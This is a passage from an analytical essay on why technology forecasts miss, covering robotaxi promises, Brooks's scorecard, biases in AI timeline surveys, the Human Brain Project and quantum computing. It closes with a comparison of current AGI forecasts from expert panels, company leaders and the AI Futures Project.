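| Waymo, owned by Google's parent company | March 2018 | Up to 20,000 new cars by about 2022, enough for a million trips a day |
| Elon Musk | April 2019 | "over a million robotaxis on the road" in 2020 |
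| Elon Musk | July 2020 | The basic functions of a car that can drive itself anywhere will be complete that year |

None of these predictions came true on time. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) keeps a longer list of twenty predictions by executives, and reports that eighteen were due by the end of 2025 and none had come true. He chose the list himself, so it can't show how often such claims fail in general, but eighteen misses are hard to blame on bad luck. Several speakers also expressed no doubt, including Musk, who introduced his prediction of a million robotaxis with "next year for sure".

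The periods covered by Musk's predictions overlapped, and one mistaken belief about the software could explain all his misses. But he made the later predictions after the earlier dates had passed, so by 2019 he had good reason to be less sure.

### How far driverless taxis have spread

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. It was operating in three cities by the end of 2024 and five by the end of 2025. By September 2026 it had reached 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), or 13 metropolitan areas, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). In October it dropped its waiting lists in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (*From the road*, Waymo, 2026).

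*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. Nearly half the miles Waymo drove there had no passenger, so the service may not yet be profitable. The four million monthly trips in Herger's title would be about 130,000 a day nationwide. That is roughly an eighth of what Waymo had in mind for 2022, but the public does now use the service every day.

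Other companies did worse. Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until late 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. General Motors closed the service in December 2024. Amazon's Zoox was operating in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco at the start of 2026. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in 2025 in about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front seat.

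Cruise's suspension persuaded many people that the idea of driverless cars had failed. In January 2024 the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described the sceptics as "ultimately validated". Later that year anyone in San Francisco could hail a Waymo. Another company had taken about seven years to deliver the service General Motors had promised within two.

### Brooks's scorecard

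Brooks is unusual among sceptics because he published dates that could prove him wrong. On 1 January 2018 he made a list of predictions about cars, robots and space travel, and promised to score them every January until 2050. Most are claims that something will not happen before a given year.

His clearest error was predicting that no driverless taxi service would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked within part of a major American city before 2032. He now accepts that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this" in 2024. In January 2026 he also thought Waymo had a good chance of reaching ten cities by the end of the year, and it passed ten by September. His prediction that such services won't reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028 is still open, though it looks less safe than it did in January.

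Brooks doesn't fully concede the San Francisco error, because Waymo's cars rely on help from remote staff in unclear situations. Waymo says that during a power cut there on 20 December 2025, its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights, but sent remote staff so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed and stationary cars added to the congestion. Brooks says the industry originally promised a car that needed no human help, and he holds the executives to that standard too. But his 2018 prediction didn't mention remote staff and compared the future service with an ordinary taxi, so a fair scorer would count it as a miss.

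"No earlier than" forecasts are also easy to get right. Brooks said in 2018 that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 9%, so he calls himself far too optimistic, yet the prediction will still count as correct. A sceptic with no insight into a technology could get every such forecast right by choosing dates far enough ahead. Brooks also gave no probabilities, so we can't tell from his scorecard whether he is well calibrated.

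### Late arrival and moving targets

Fusion's defenders blame its missed dates on a lack of money. Driverless car companies had plenty of money, including $5.6 billion that Waymo raised before its 2025 expansion, and still missed their dates by years. This weakens the claim that ERDA's reactor would have run in 1998 if Congress had paid for it.

People in both fields changed their targets. ITER dropped its first plasma test, while carmakers went from promising a private car that could drive anywhere to running taxis in chosen areas with remote help. Advocates benefit when they present the easier achievement as the one they promised. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake and dismiss an important service because it isn't the one originally forecast. For example, a taxi company would have misjudged its own market if it had ignored Waymo because Tesla owners still had to supervise their cars.

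Forecasters now have deployment data for driverless cars but not for fusion. They can count Waymo's cities and rides every month, estimate its growth, and check the estimate within a year. No fusion power station exists yet, and nobody has run a reactor that makes all its own tritium. Waymo's success after years of ridicule is a good reason not to dismiss fusion just because its earlier predicted dates were wrong, but it doesn't show that fusion companies are right about the 2030s.

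## Why advocates and experts give different dates

Most fusion companies expect a commercial plant by the 2030s, and physicists outside them are more doubtful. The companies may know things that outsiders don't, but they also need investors and employ people who believed in fusion enough to join. Each of these can make their dates earlier, so we can't tell from the gap alone which group is wrong.

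### Who enters the field

AI Impacts assumes that a person's AI timeline depends on what they know about AI and on unrelated things, such as their general optimism. Optimists are more likely to become AI researchers, and the most optimistic researchers are more likely to work on AGI. The field's forecasts will therefore be earlier than those of randomly chosen people who had learned the same facts.

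Suppose 200 equally well-informed students are choosing careers. Half expect human-level AI in 20 years and half in 60, so the average is 40. If 40 of the optimists and 10 of the pessimists go into AI, the average forecast is 28 years inside the field and 44 among everyone else. The field's average is 12 years earlier than the whole group's, while the others' average is only 4 years later, because the field is smaller. Career choice alone produces this gap, without anyone learning anything new or being insincere.

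If this happens in practice, AI researchers should give earlier dates than other people. The best-known test at first seemed to find no difference. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. Of the 62 predictions labelled "expert", 34% put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 39% of the other 33. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were no different from non-expert predictions, or from those that had already failed.

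Armstrong and Sotala compared experts with non-experts using a spreadsheet column they had misread. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the column recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of the possible methods. Kurzweil and Brooks were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

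AI Impacts (2015) sorted an edited version of the dataset by occupation. For each person, it took the first year in which they implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. Armstrong also recounted how many predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Their median year | Share of all the group's predictions 10–25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% |
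| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% |

The groups differ as we would expect from selection, though the samples are tiny. The clustering at around twenty years also looks less suspicious than it did, because it is strong only among AGI researchers and futurists. Armstrong's use of midpoints may have produced some of the clustering. For example, if he read "within forty years" as a range, he would have recorded it as twenty years.

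AI Impacts estimated that the selection bias was no larger than the gaps between the groups' forecasts, which were about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more between AI researchers and everyone else. It acknowledged that expertise could also explain these gaps. After the progress of the past few years, the AGI researchers' median of 2033 looks far more plausible than the other AI researchers' 2051 or everyone else's 2101. Adding twenty years to the AGI researchers' forecast to correct for selection would probably have made it less accurate.

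### Wishful dates and published dates

People may also predict that a technology will arrive just in time to save their own lives. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces this idea to the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who reportedly looked at public predictions of when people would upload their minds to computers. The dates matched the years in which the predictors would turn seventy, but nobody kept the data.

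The AI predictions don't fit this pattern. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 of them, and only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If people set dates this way, a 70-year-old would expect a much shorter wait than a 30-year-old, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017). Wishful thinking could still affect forecasts of technologies that would directly prevent death, such as treatments for ageing.

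Publication can also favor early forecasts. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* uses the hypothetical example of ten people writing books about the year 2050, each expecting human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, while the rest have no reason to, so a reader who collects the predictions will find only early ones. People also like to say surprising things, and publishers prefer dangers that are close.

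Surveys should suffer less from this, since they also reach people with nothing exciting to say. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. Three surveys gave medians 7 to 23 years later than the statements, three gave similar dates, and one was two years earlier. AI Impacts concluded that publication bias makes the median date earlier by less than a decade. Surveys can still mislead if optimists are more likely to answer, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Their answers could still be skewed by who chooses to become an AI researcher.

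### What a promise attracts

De Grey argued that donors want dates, and sociologists who study expectations in science have observed the same thing. Nerlich (2017) quotes the article that helped to found this research, according to which expectations attract "necessary allies", including investors, regulators and users, and create obligations among them. A promise can therefore help to bring about what it describes, because a machine promised for 2035 is more likely to exist by then if enough people believe in it to fund it.

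Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, interviewed people involved in transplanting animal organs into humans. In the early 1990s a British company had expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. A decade later, everyone they quoted thought the early hopes had been naive. A biotechnology researcher said that stem cells would run into the same "brick walls" and that scientists who needed money were under pressure to exaggerate. But a kidney surgeon who had been through the same disappointment thought stem cell research would move quite quickly.

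Brown and Michael explain such differences with the "certainty trough", an idea from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. People who produce knowledge are uncertain about it because they see how often experiments go wrong. Rivals and opponents are also uncertain. People who use the knowledge without producing it, such as investors and patients, are the most confident. A scientist can be both a producer and a user, cautious as a researcher and certain when raising money for a company. This may be why the same person sometimes gives a wide range of dates in a journal and a single early date in an interview.

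An entrepreneur can also gain from a rising share price years before the promised date, while investors and patients bear most of the loss if the date is missed. The company's promise about animal organs was too optimistic, but the disappointment that followed was also excessive. Surgeons transplanted a genetically modified pig heart into a patient in 2022 and a pig kidney in 2024, and formal kidney trials began in 2025, almost thirty years after the company's date.

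Advocates who warn about a technology have a similar incentive, because a frightening date can attract readers and donations as well as a hopeful one can. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asks why pessimistic stories about AI have been so successful with the public.

### Why people believe confident speakers

Experiments suggest that listeners often reward people for sounding certain. In the three experiments in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, college students assessed two fictional financial advisers who gave the chances that various shares would rise. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser to the fairly well-calibrated one, and took the confidence as a sign of knowledge. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, people sold advice to one another. Overconfidence helped them sell it, and they became more overconfident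 when they had to compete for customers.

Overconfidence is riskier for advisers whose errors become known. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found that confident advisers gained credibility if they were accurate and had little if they were not. A forecast about a technology twenty years away won't be checked until long after the money has been spent.

Listeners don't seem to dislike uncertainty itself. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...* (2023), Gaertig and Simmons ran twelve studies with 17,615 participants. Most participants predicted the results of sports events and then saw another forecast. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points in a football game. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In eleven of the twelve studies, people who saw the range were at least slightly more likely to follow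 the advice. In the earlier *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, people marked down advisers who said they were "not sure" but not those who gave ranges or probabilities.

Most of the forecasts in the 2023 studies came from statistical models and concerned events a few days away, so the results may not apply to a founder asking for ten years of funding. Still, they weaken the excuse that the public will only listen to a single date. An advocate could probably say "2032 to 2050, most likely about 2038" without losing much of the audience.

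### The Human Brain Project

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED conference in Oxford that his team could build a human brain within ten years. He said they would then send a hologram to talk to the audience. Markram ran the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which was building detailed computer simulations of brain tissue and had by then simulated about 10,000 neurons of a rat's cortex.

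A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. To reach that number by 2019, the team would have had to double the size of its simulation every five months. By Kurzweil's figures, computing power per dollar was doubling about once a year, so cheaper computers could have provided a thousandfold gain. The remaining factor of more than 8,000 would have had to come from money and better methods, and nobody had measured most of the connections that the simulation was supposed to copy.

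In January 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's proposal, the Human Brain Project, as one of two flagship research programmes, each with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. The project also covered medical data, robotics and new kinds of computer, but the simulated brain attracted most of the publicity. Markram argued that neuroscientists already had a lot of data and that a simulation would finally combine it. Nobody can tell how much his date helped the proposal win.

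In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists published an open letter to the Commission, and several hundred more later signed. They thought the project's approach was so narrow that it would probably fail, and they objected to its leaders dropping cognition research from its core. They asked for an independent review and threatened to boycott the project's funding. Some of them had an interest in the outcome, because the project could take money from other kinds of brain research. But a mediation committee largely agreed with them in March 2015. The project replaced its three-man executive, which had included Markram, and turned towards building research tools.

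The project ended in September 2023 after spending about €607 million, two-thirds of it from the EU. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, two computers modelled on networks of neurons, a shared online research platform called EBRAINS, and personalised brain models that doctors were testing as a guide to epilepsy surgery. It did not produce a simulated human brain. The atlas and the epilepsy models may prove worth the money, but they don't make the 2009 forecast more accurate. Lack of funds is a weak excuse for the missed forecast, because the project received more than half of the planned €1 billion.

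### Quantum computers

Makers of quantum computers also publish dates. These machines store information in qubits, which are so prone to error that a useful computer must combine many physical qubits into each reliable "logical" one. In 2025, IBM planned a machine with 200 logical qubits for 2029 and one with 2,000 for 2033. IonQ planned 40,000 to 80,000 logical qubits for 2030.

Michele Mosca and Marco Piani survey quantum-computing specialists every year for the Global Risk Institute. They ask how likely it is that a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, in 24 hours or less. The specialists choose from bands such as "less than 30%", so the averages are ranges. In the December 2024 edition, 32 specialists gave an average chance of 19–34% that this would happen within ten years, up from 17–31% a year earlier.

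IBM's plan for 2029 is consistent with those figures, because its machine would have 200 logical qubits and a 2025 estimate says breaking RSA-2048 takes roughly 1,400. IonQ's plan seems to conflict with them. A machine with 40,000 good logical qubits would have many more than it needed, though it might still be too slow to break RSA-2048 within a day. The specialists thought a machine that could do so would more likely than not still not exist in 2034.

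A company's dates can be reliable. In 2020 IBM said it would build chips with 127 qubits in 2021, 433 in 2022 and 1,121 in 2023, and it met all three dates. It was forecasting its own engineering work, over a short period, with a number that anyone could check. But most customers want to know when the machines will be useful, which is hard to predict from a count of error-prone qubits.

### What pushes specialists towards later dates

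Specialists have reputations to protect, and that can distort their forecasts as much as fundraising distorts an advocate's. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) analysed an expert who wants to seem well informed. They showed mathematically that this expert typically won't report his evidence truthfully, and that listeners can learn only part of what he knows.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one technology in ten arrives early, and an expert's private evidence points the right way 75% of the time. If the evidence points to an early arrival, the chance of one rises from 10% to 25%, which would be useful for a listener to know. But an expert who hides that evidence and says "late" will still be right three times in four. If all the experts in a field do this, they will appear to agree that the technology is far away, even though many have seen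 signs that it might be close.

A late date is also safe for the forecaster because nobody will check it soon. *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong's first account of the AI dataset, describes the stereotype of a forecaster who gets credit for raising an issue and has retired by the time the date passes. A specialist who says "not for fifty years" is even less likely to have to answer for the prediction.

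Specialists also know their own field's obstacles much better than they know what other fields might contribute. For decades, biologists tried to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Janet Thornton, who had long worked on protein structure, said in 2020 that she had begun to think nobody would solve the problem in her lifetime. That year an AI system from DeepMind predicted most of the shapes in a standard test about as accurately as laboratory experiments could. Knowing more about proteins would not have helped a forecaster much, because the advance came from machine learning.

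Attachment to familiar methods has a similar effect. Rutherford judged atomic power by the proton experiments he knew, but the method that worked used neutrons. A researcher who has spent thirty years on one method will see clearly why it can't deliver soon, but may have little reason to look for another that would make that work less valuable.

Selection affects sceptics as well. In the example of the 200 students, those who stayed out of AI were four years too pessimistic on average. The effect could be larger in a small group, such as researchers who left a field because they lost faith in it.

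### Why a motive doesn't settle the question

Everyone in these disputes has something to gain, so their motives can't show who is right. Waymo had a strong commercial reason to say that driverless taxis would work, and the taxis did work. The critics of the Human Brain Project were competing with it for funding, and their main criticism was correct.

Insiders may also have evidence that others haven't seen, such as unpublished test results or a supplier's prices. A motive makes their claims less informative but doesn't turn them into evidence for the opposite. For example, a listener might give a 30% chance that a company's machine will arrive by 2035. The company would announce that date 95% of the time if the machine were on course, and 60% of the time if it were not, because it needs investors. Hearing the announcement should raise the listener's estimate to about 40%. If a neutral laboratory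 would make the same announcement 95% of the time when the machine was on course and 20% of the time when it was not, its announcement should raise the estimate from 30% to about 67%.

Silence from the company would be much stronger evidence. The company would fail to announce the date only 5% of the time if the machine were on course, but 40% of the time if it were not, so the listener's estimate that it is on course should fall to about 5%. For the same reason, a delay that an advocate admits deserves more weight than one that a rival predicts. In 2026 the leaders of AI companies have both large financial interests and private evidence, so neither is enough reason on its own to accept or dismiss their dates.

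### Telling bias from knowledge

A bet gives a forecaster a reason to be honest, but how strong a reason depends on the odds and the stake. Someone who accepts an even bet shows only that they think the chance is above 50%. An advocate who claims 95% should be willing to risk $19 to win $1. The stake also has to matter to the person. Kurzweil and Kapor bet $10,000 each on the Turing test, but losing that much would matter little to a founder whose early date brings in $10 million. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that scientists would identify the brain activity behind consciousness within 25 years. Koch conceded in 2023 and offered to make the same bet for another 25 years.

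A record of scored forecasts shows more about a speaker's accuracy than a single bet does, and it can also discourage exaggeration. Sah and colleagues found that inaccurate advisers lose credibility once people know their results, so publishing those results gives speakers a reason not to exaggerate. Few advocates or specialists have enough finished forecasts for a reliable score, but both could start by giving short-term probabilities alongside the distant date. Insiders with real private knowledge should predict the next two years of progress better than outsiders.

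Committed intermediate milestones are often the most practical way to test a forecast about a technology that is decades away. After his TED talk, Markram's team published a schedule with a simulated rat brain of about 100 million cells in 2014 and a human brain in 2023. In 2015 the team published its most detailed simulation so far, which had about 31,000 neurons, more than 3,000 times fewer than the schedule required. A funder who checked would have seen the shortfall eight years before the final date.

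## What experts and advocates now forecast for AI

In spring 2026 the median expert on a large forecasting panel put AGI at 2050, if it arrives this century. That November the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Part of this gap of more than twenty years comes from differences between the questions, and the rest comes from disagreement, mainly over how much AI will speed up its own development.

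### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI), and when they would be able to do the same for every occupation (full automation of labour). For both questions, it told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. For the first three surveys, the table shows the date by which the researchers' combined forecasts gave each milestone a 50% chance.

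| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks in both 2022 and 2023, and the expected date moved earlier by only one year on average and moved later for 11 of them. Most of the tasks were expected within ten years, so a smaller shift is natural, but the wait for HLMI fell by about a third. Researchers seem to have based their HLMI date on a general impression, which can change quickly, rather than on the tasks that machines still had to master.

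The 2023 respondents didn't rule out an early arrival. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027.

About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. Grace reports in *FAQ* that people with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely than average to respond and expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner. If everyone had responded, the forecast date would probably have been slightly earlier.

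### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is more recent and draws on more professions. It is a three-year project (*Introducing LEAP*) that surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions.

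Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel about AGI. It defined this as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

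The 2050 date is a conditional forecast, so it is earlier than the experts' overall forecast. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with the overall chance reaching 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the two median answers may come from different people. The experts were also predicting when their fellow panellists would agree, which could be some time after the technology arrives.

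The same experts expect AI to have large effects much sooner. The institute asked them to rate AI's impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale, where electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. On average they gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, for a total chance of 70% that AI will matter at least as much as electricity. The superforecasters' total was about 66%. If "transformative" means on the scale of electricity, experts are much closer to the advocates than their AGI dates suggest.

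The panel's experts also disagree widely. The most optimistic quarter expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 50% of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10%, according to the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

### What company leaders have said

Wladawsky-Berger contrasts the panel with the leaders of AI companies, who expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Their individual statements vary more than that range suggests. The table also includes a forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes Clark's forecast as evidence that AI progress may accelerate.

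| Speaker | When | Claim | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | April 2024 | AI cleverer than the cleverest human within two years | "probably" |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2024 | Superintelligence is possible in "a few thousand days", but may take longer | None |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | February 2025 | AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 | "almost certainly" by 2030 |
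| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2025 | AGI by 2030 | About 50% |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | A goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | None |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028 | 60% |

Hassabis and Clark gave numbers that someone can score. Amodei's "almost certainly" is the strongest claim in the table, since it would mean about 93% on Kent's scale. But it would be hard to decide whether a "country of geniuses" had arrived. Altman committed to very little. Three thousand days from his statement ends in late 2032, and he allowed that it might take longer. OpenAI's date is a target, and Altman said the company might totally fail to meet it. A company can sensibly aim for something it thinks has a 30% chance of success, so reporters shouldn't treat the target as a forecast.

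Many employees of these companies have avoided naming a date. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 of them signed in July, says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

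The AI Futures Project gives much more of its reasoning than the company leaders do. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published the group's latest forecast on 10 November. It covers two milestones:

- **Superhuman AI researcher.** A company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Every member of the group thinks this will probably happen in 2027.
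- **Top-expert-dominating AI.** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it can automate all white-collar work. The group gives this a 35–65% chance before 2028.

Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by a substantial amount.

The group's main new evidence came from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of an effect that large by November had been under 4%. At that time, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the shortest wait, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher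 before 2029 at only 50%.

They tried several ways of turning the recent evidence into a date.

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI increases their output | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
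| Extend the growing benefit to research from each point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, which assumes that better software alone can cause runaway progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the cases that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The February date moves later if the model must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026.

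The agreement between these methods provides less support than it seems to, because they rely on much the same evidence. Several use figures from one company or its staff, and all assume that a recent burst of progress will continue. METR also said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3 times, AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2, and the case for an earlier forecast would be much weaker.

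Lifland and colleagues acknowledged several of these weaknesses. They had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn their main conclusions. They warned that staff might exaggerate how much AI helps them. They also couldn't reach strong conclusions about why their earlier model had been wrong. That model had put the chance of the present situation below 4%, so it isn't an obvious guide to the following year. But it underestimated progress, so its error is no reason to prefer a much later date.

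News reports often leave out the probabilities attached to forecasts. On 19 November, for example, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year".

### How wording changes the answer

The AI Impacts surveys show how much a forecast can depend on the wording of the question. AI Impacts randomly assigned each researcher a milestone, then asked half of them for the year in which it would reach a stated probability and the other half for its probability by a stated year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the median answers from 2023 before any statistical processing.

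| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| How many years until HLMI has a 50% chance? | 20 (2043) |
| What is the chance of HLMI within 20 years? | 30% |
| How many years until full automation of labour has a 50% chance? | 70 (2093) |
| What is the chance of full automation of labour within 20 years? | 2% |

The researchers whom AI Impacts asked to name a year gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2043, while those asked to name a probability gave it a 30% chance by then. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and found that HLMI reached a 50% chance in 2040 (after 17 years) for the first group and in 2057 (after 34 years) for the second.

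The choice of milestone matters even more. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together, but in 2023 researchers' forecasts put them 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that full automation of labour is different because companies must also deploy the machines, but AI Impacts had told respondents to ignore adoption. The order of the questions may explain more. Before giving a date for full automation, researchers had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which may have reminded them of obstacles that the HLMI question did not.

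Each researcher gave three points, such as the years at which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each set, but their type of curve can generally match only two points exactly. One researcher gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed.

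Two other choices made a large difference. Adamczewski counted the HLMI and full-automation answers equally, as two versions of one question. For each year, he also took the median of the researchers' probabilities, where Grace and colleagues had taken the average. Suppose three researchers give a milestone a 1%, 5% and 60% chance by 2040. The average is 22%, mostly because of one person, while the median is 5%. His combined forecast was:

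- a 20% chance by 2048
- a 50% chance by 2073
- an 80% chance by 2103.

Adamczewski was fairly confident about merging the two milestones but had very little confidence that the median was better than the average. The same survey can therefore support 2047, 2073 or 2116 as the researchers' date, but most people hear only 2047. Of the 20 academic articles he looked at that cited the survey, seven reported either milestone, and six of those gave only HLMI.

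A single date also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. In Adamczewski's analysis, a quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. An advocate who expects it by then agrees with many specialists.

LEAP had a different problem with wording. Its first round described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would outdo any human software engineer and complete years of research in days or weeks. The institute asked panellists what share of the panel would say each scenario best matched reality, then reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. A critic who writes as titotal objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

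The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The earlier wording, which Wladawsky-Berger had repeated in December 2025, gave 23% as the probability of rapid progress. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, and so gave rapid progress no chance, would still answer 23% if they expected that share of the others to interpret the descriptions differently and call it rapid. The result is some evidence that the panel did not expect rapid progress by 2030, but the 23% cannot be compared directly with Clark's 60%.

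### What wording doesn't explain

Respondents to the 2023 survey gave 2040 even under the most favourable wording, so differences between the questions can't explain the whole gap. LEAP's AGI and the AI Futures Project's top-expert-dominating AI are the two most similar milestones. LEAP's performance standard is lower, since its AGI need only beat a professional at the 90th percentile. Yet the LEAP panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of reaching it by 2039, while the AI Futures Project gives its harder milestone a 35–65% chance before 2028.

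The condition that nobody slows AI down explains a little more of the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast and the panel's. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems, so a slowdown is a real possibility. If it had a 30% chance and would rule out the milestone before 2028, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range would fall from 50% to 35%, which is still well above the panel's figure for a date twelve years later.

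The largest remaining disagreement is about whether AI will greatly speed up AI research. In 2023, the median AI researcher gave roughly an even chance that the argument for such a feedback loop was broadly correct. But the question was about the period after HLMI, when AI would already do nearly all research. The AI Futures Project thinks the acceleration has already begun and will help produce the milestone.

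In a 2025 pilot study described in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters gave 8%, but raised their estimate to 18% when asked to assume that AI did better than human researchers on month-long projects. Their doubt was therefore partly about whether AI would become good enough at research, but most of them still didn't expect a threefold speed-up even if it did.

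Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers may have inside knowledge, optimists may be more likely to work at those companies, or both.

Evidence of a speed-up has grown since then, though much of it comes from the AI companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Anthropic's researchers thought a model called Claude Mythos Preview had made them about four times as productive, but describes this estimate as probably too high. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, the same model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

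Better decisions and faster coding don't speed up the whole research process by the same factor. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers face unclear goals and often wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model. If AI made half of a project four times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the project would finish only 1.6 times as fast. METR's November estimate is more useful than staff surveys because it concerns the overall pace of progress. It gives the AI Futures Project a good reason to think AI is already speeding up research, but it can't show how long the effect will keep growing.

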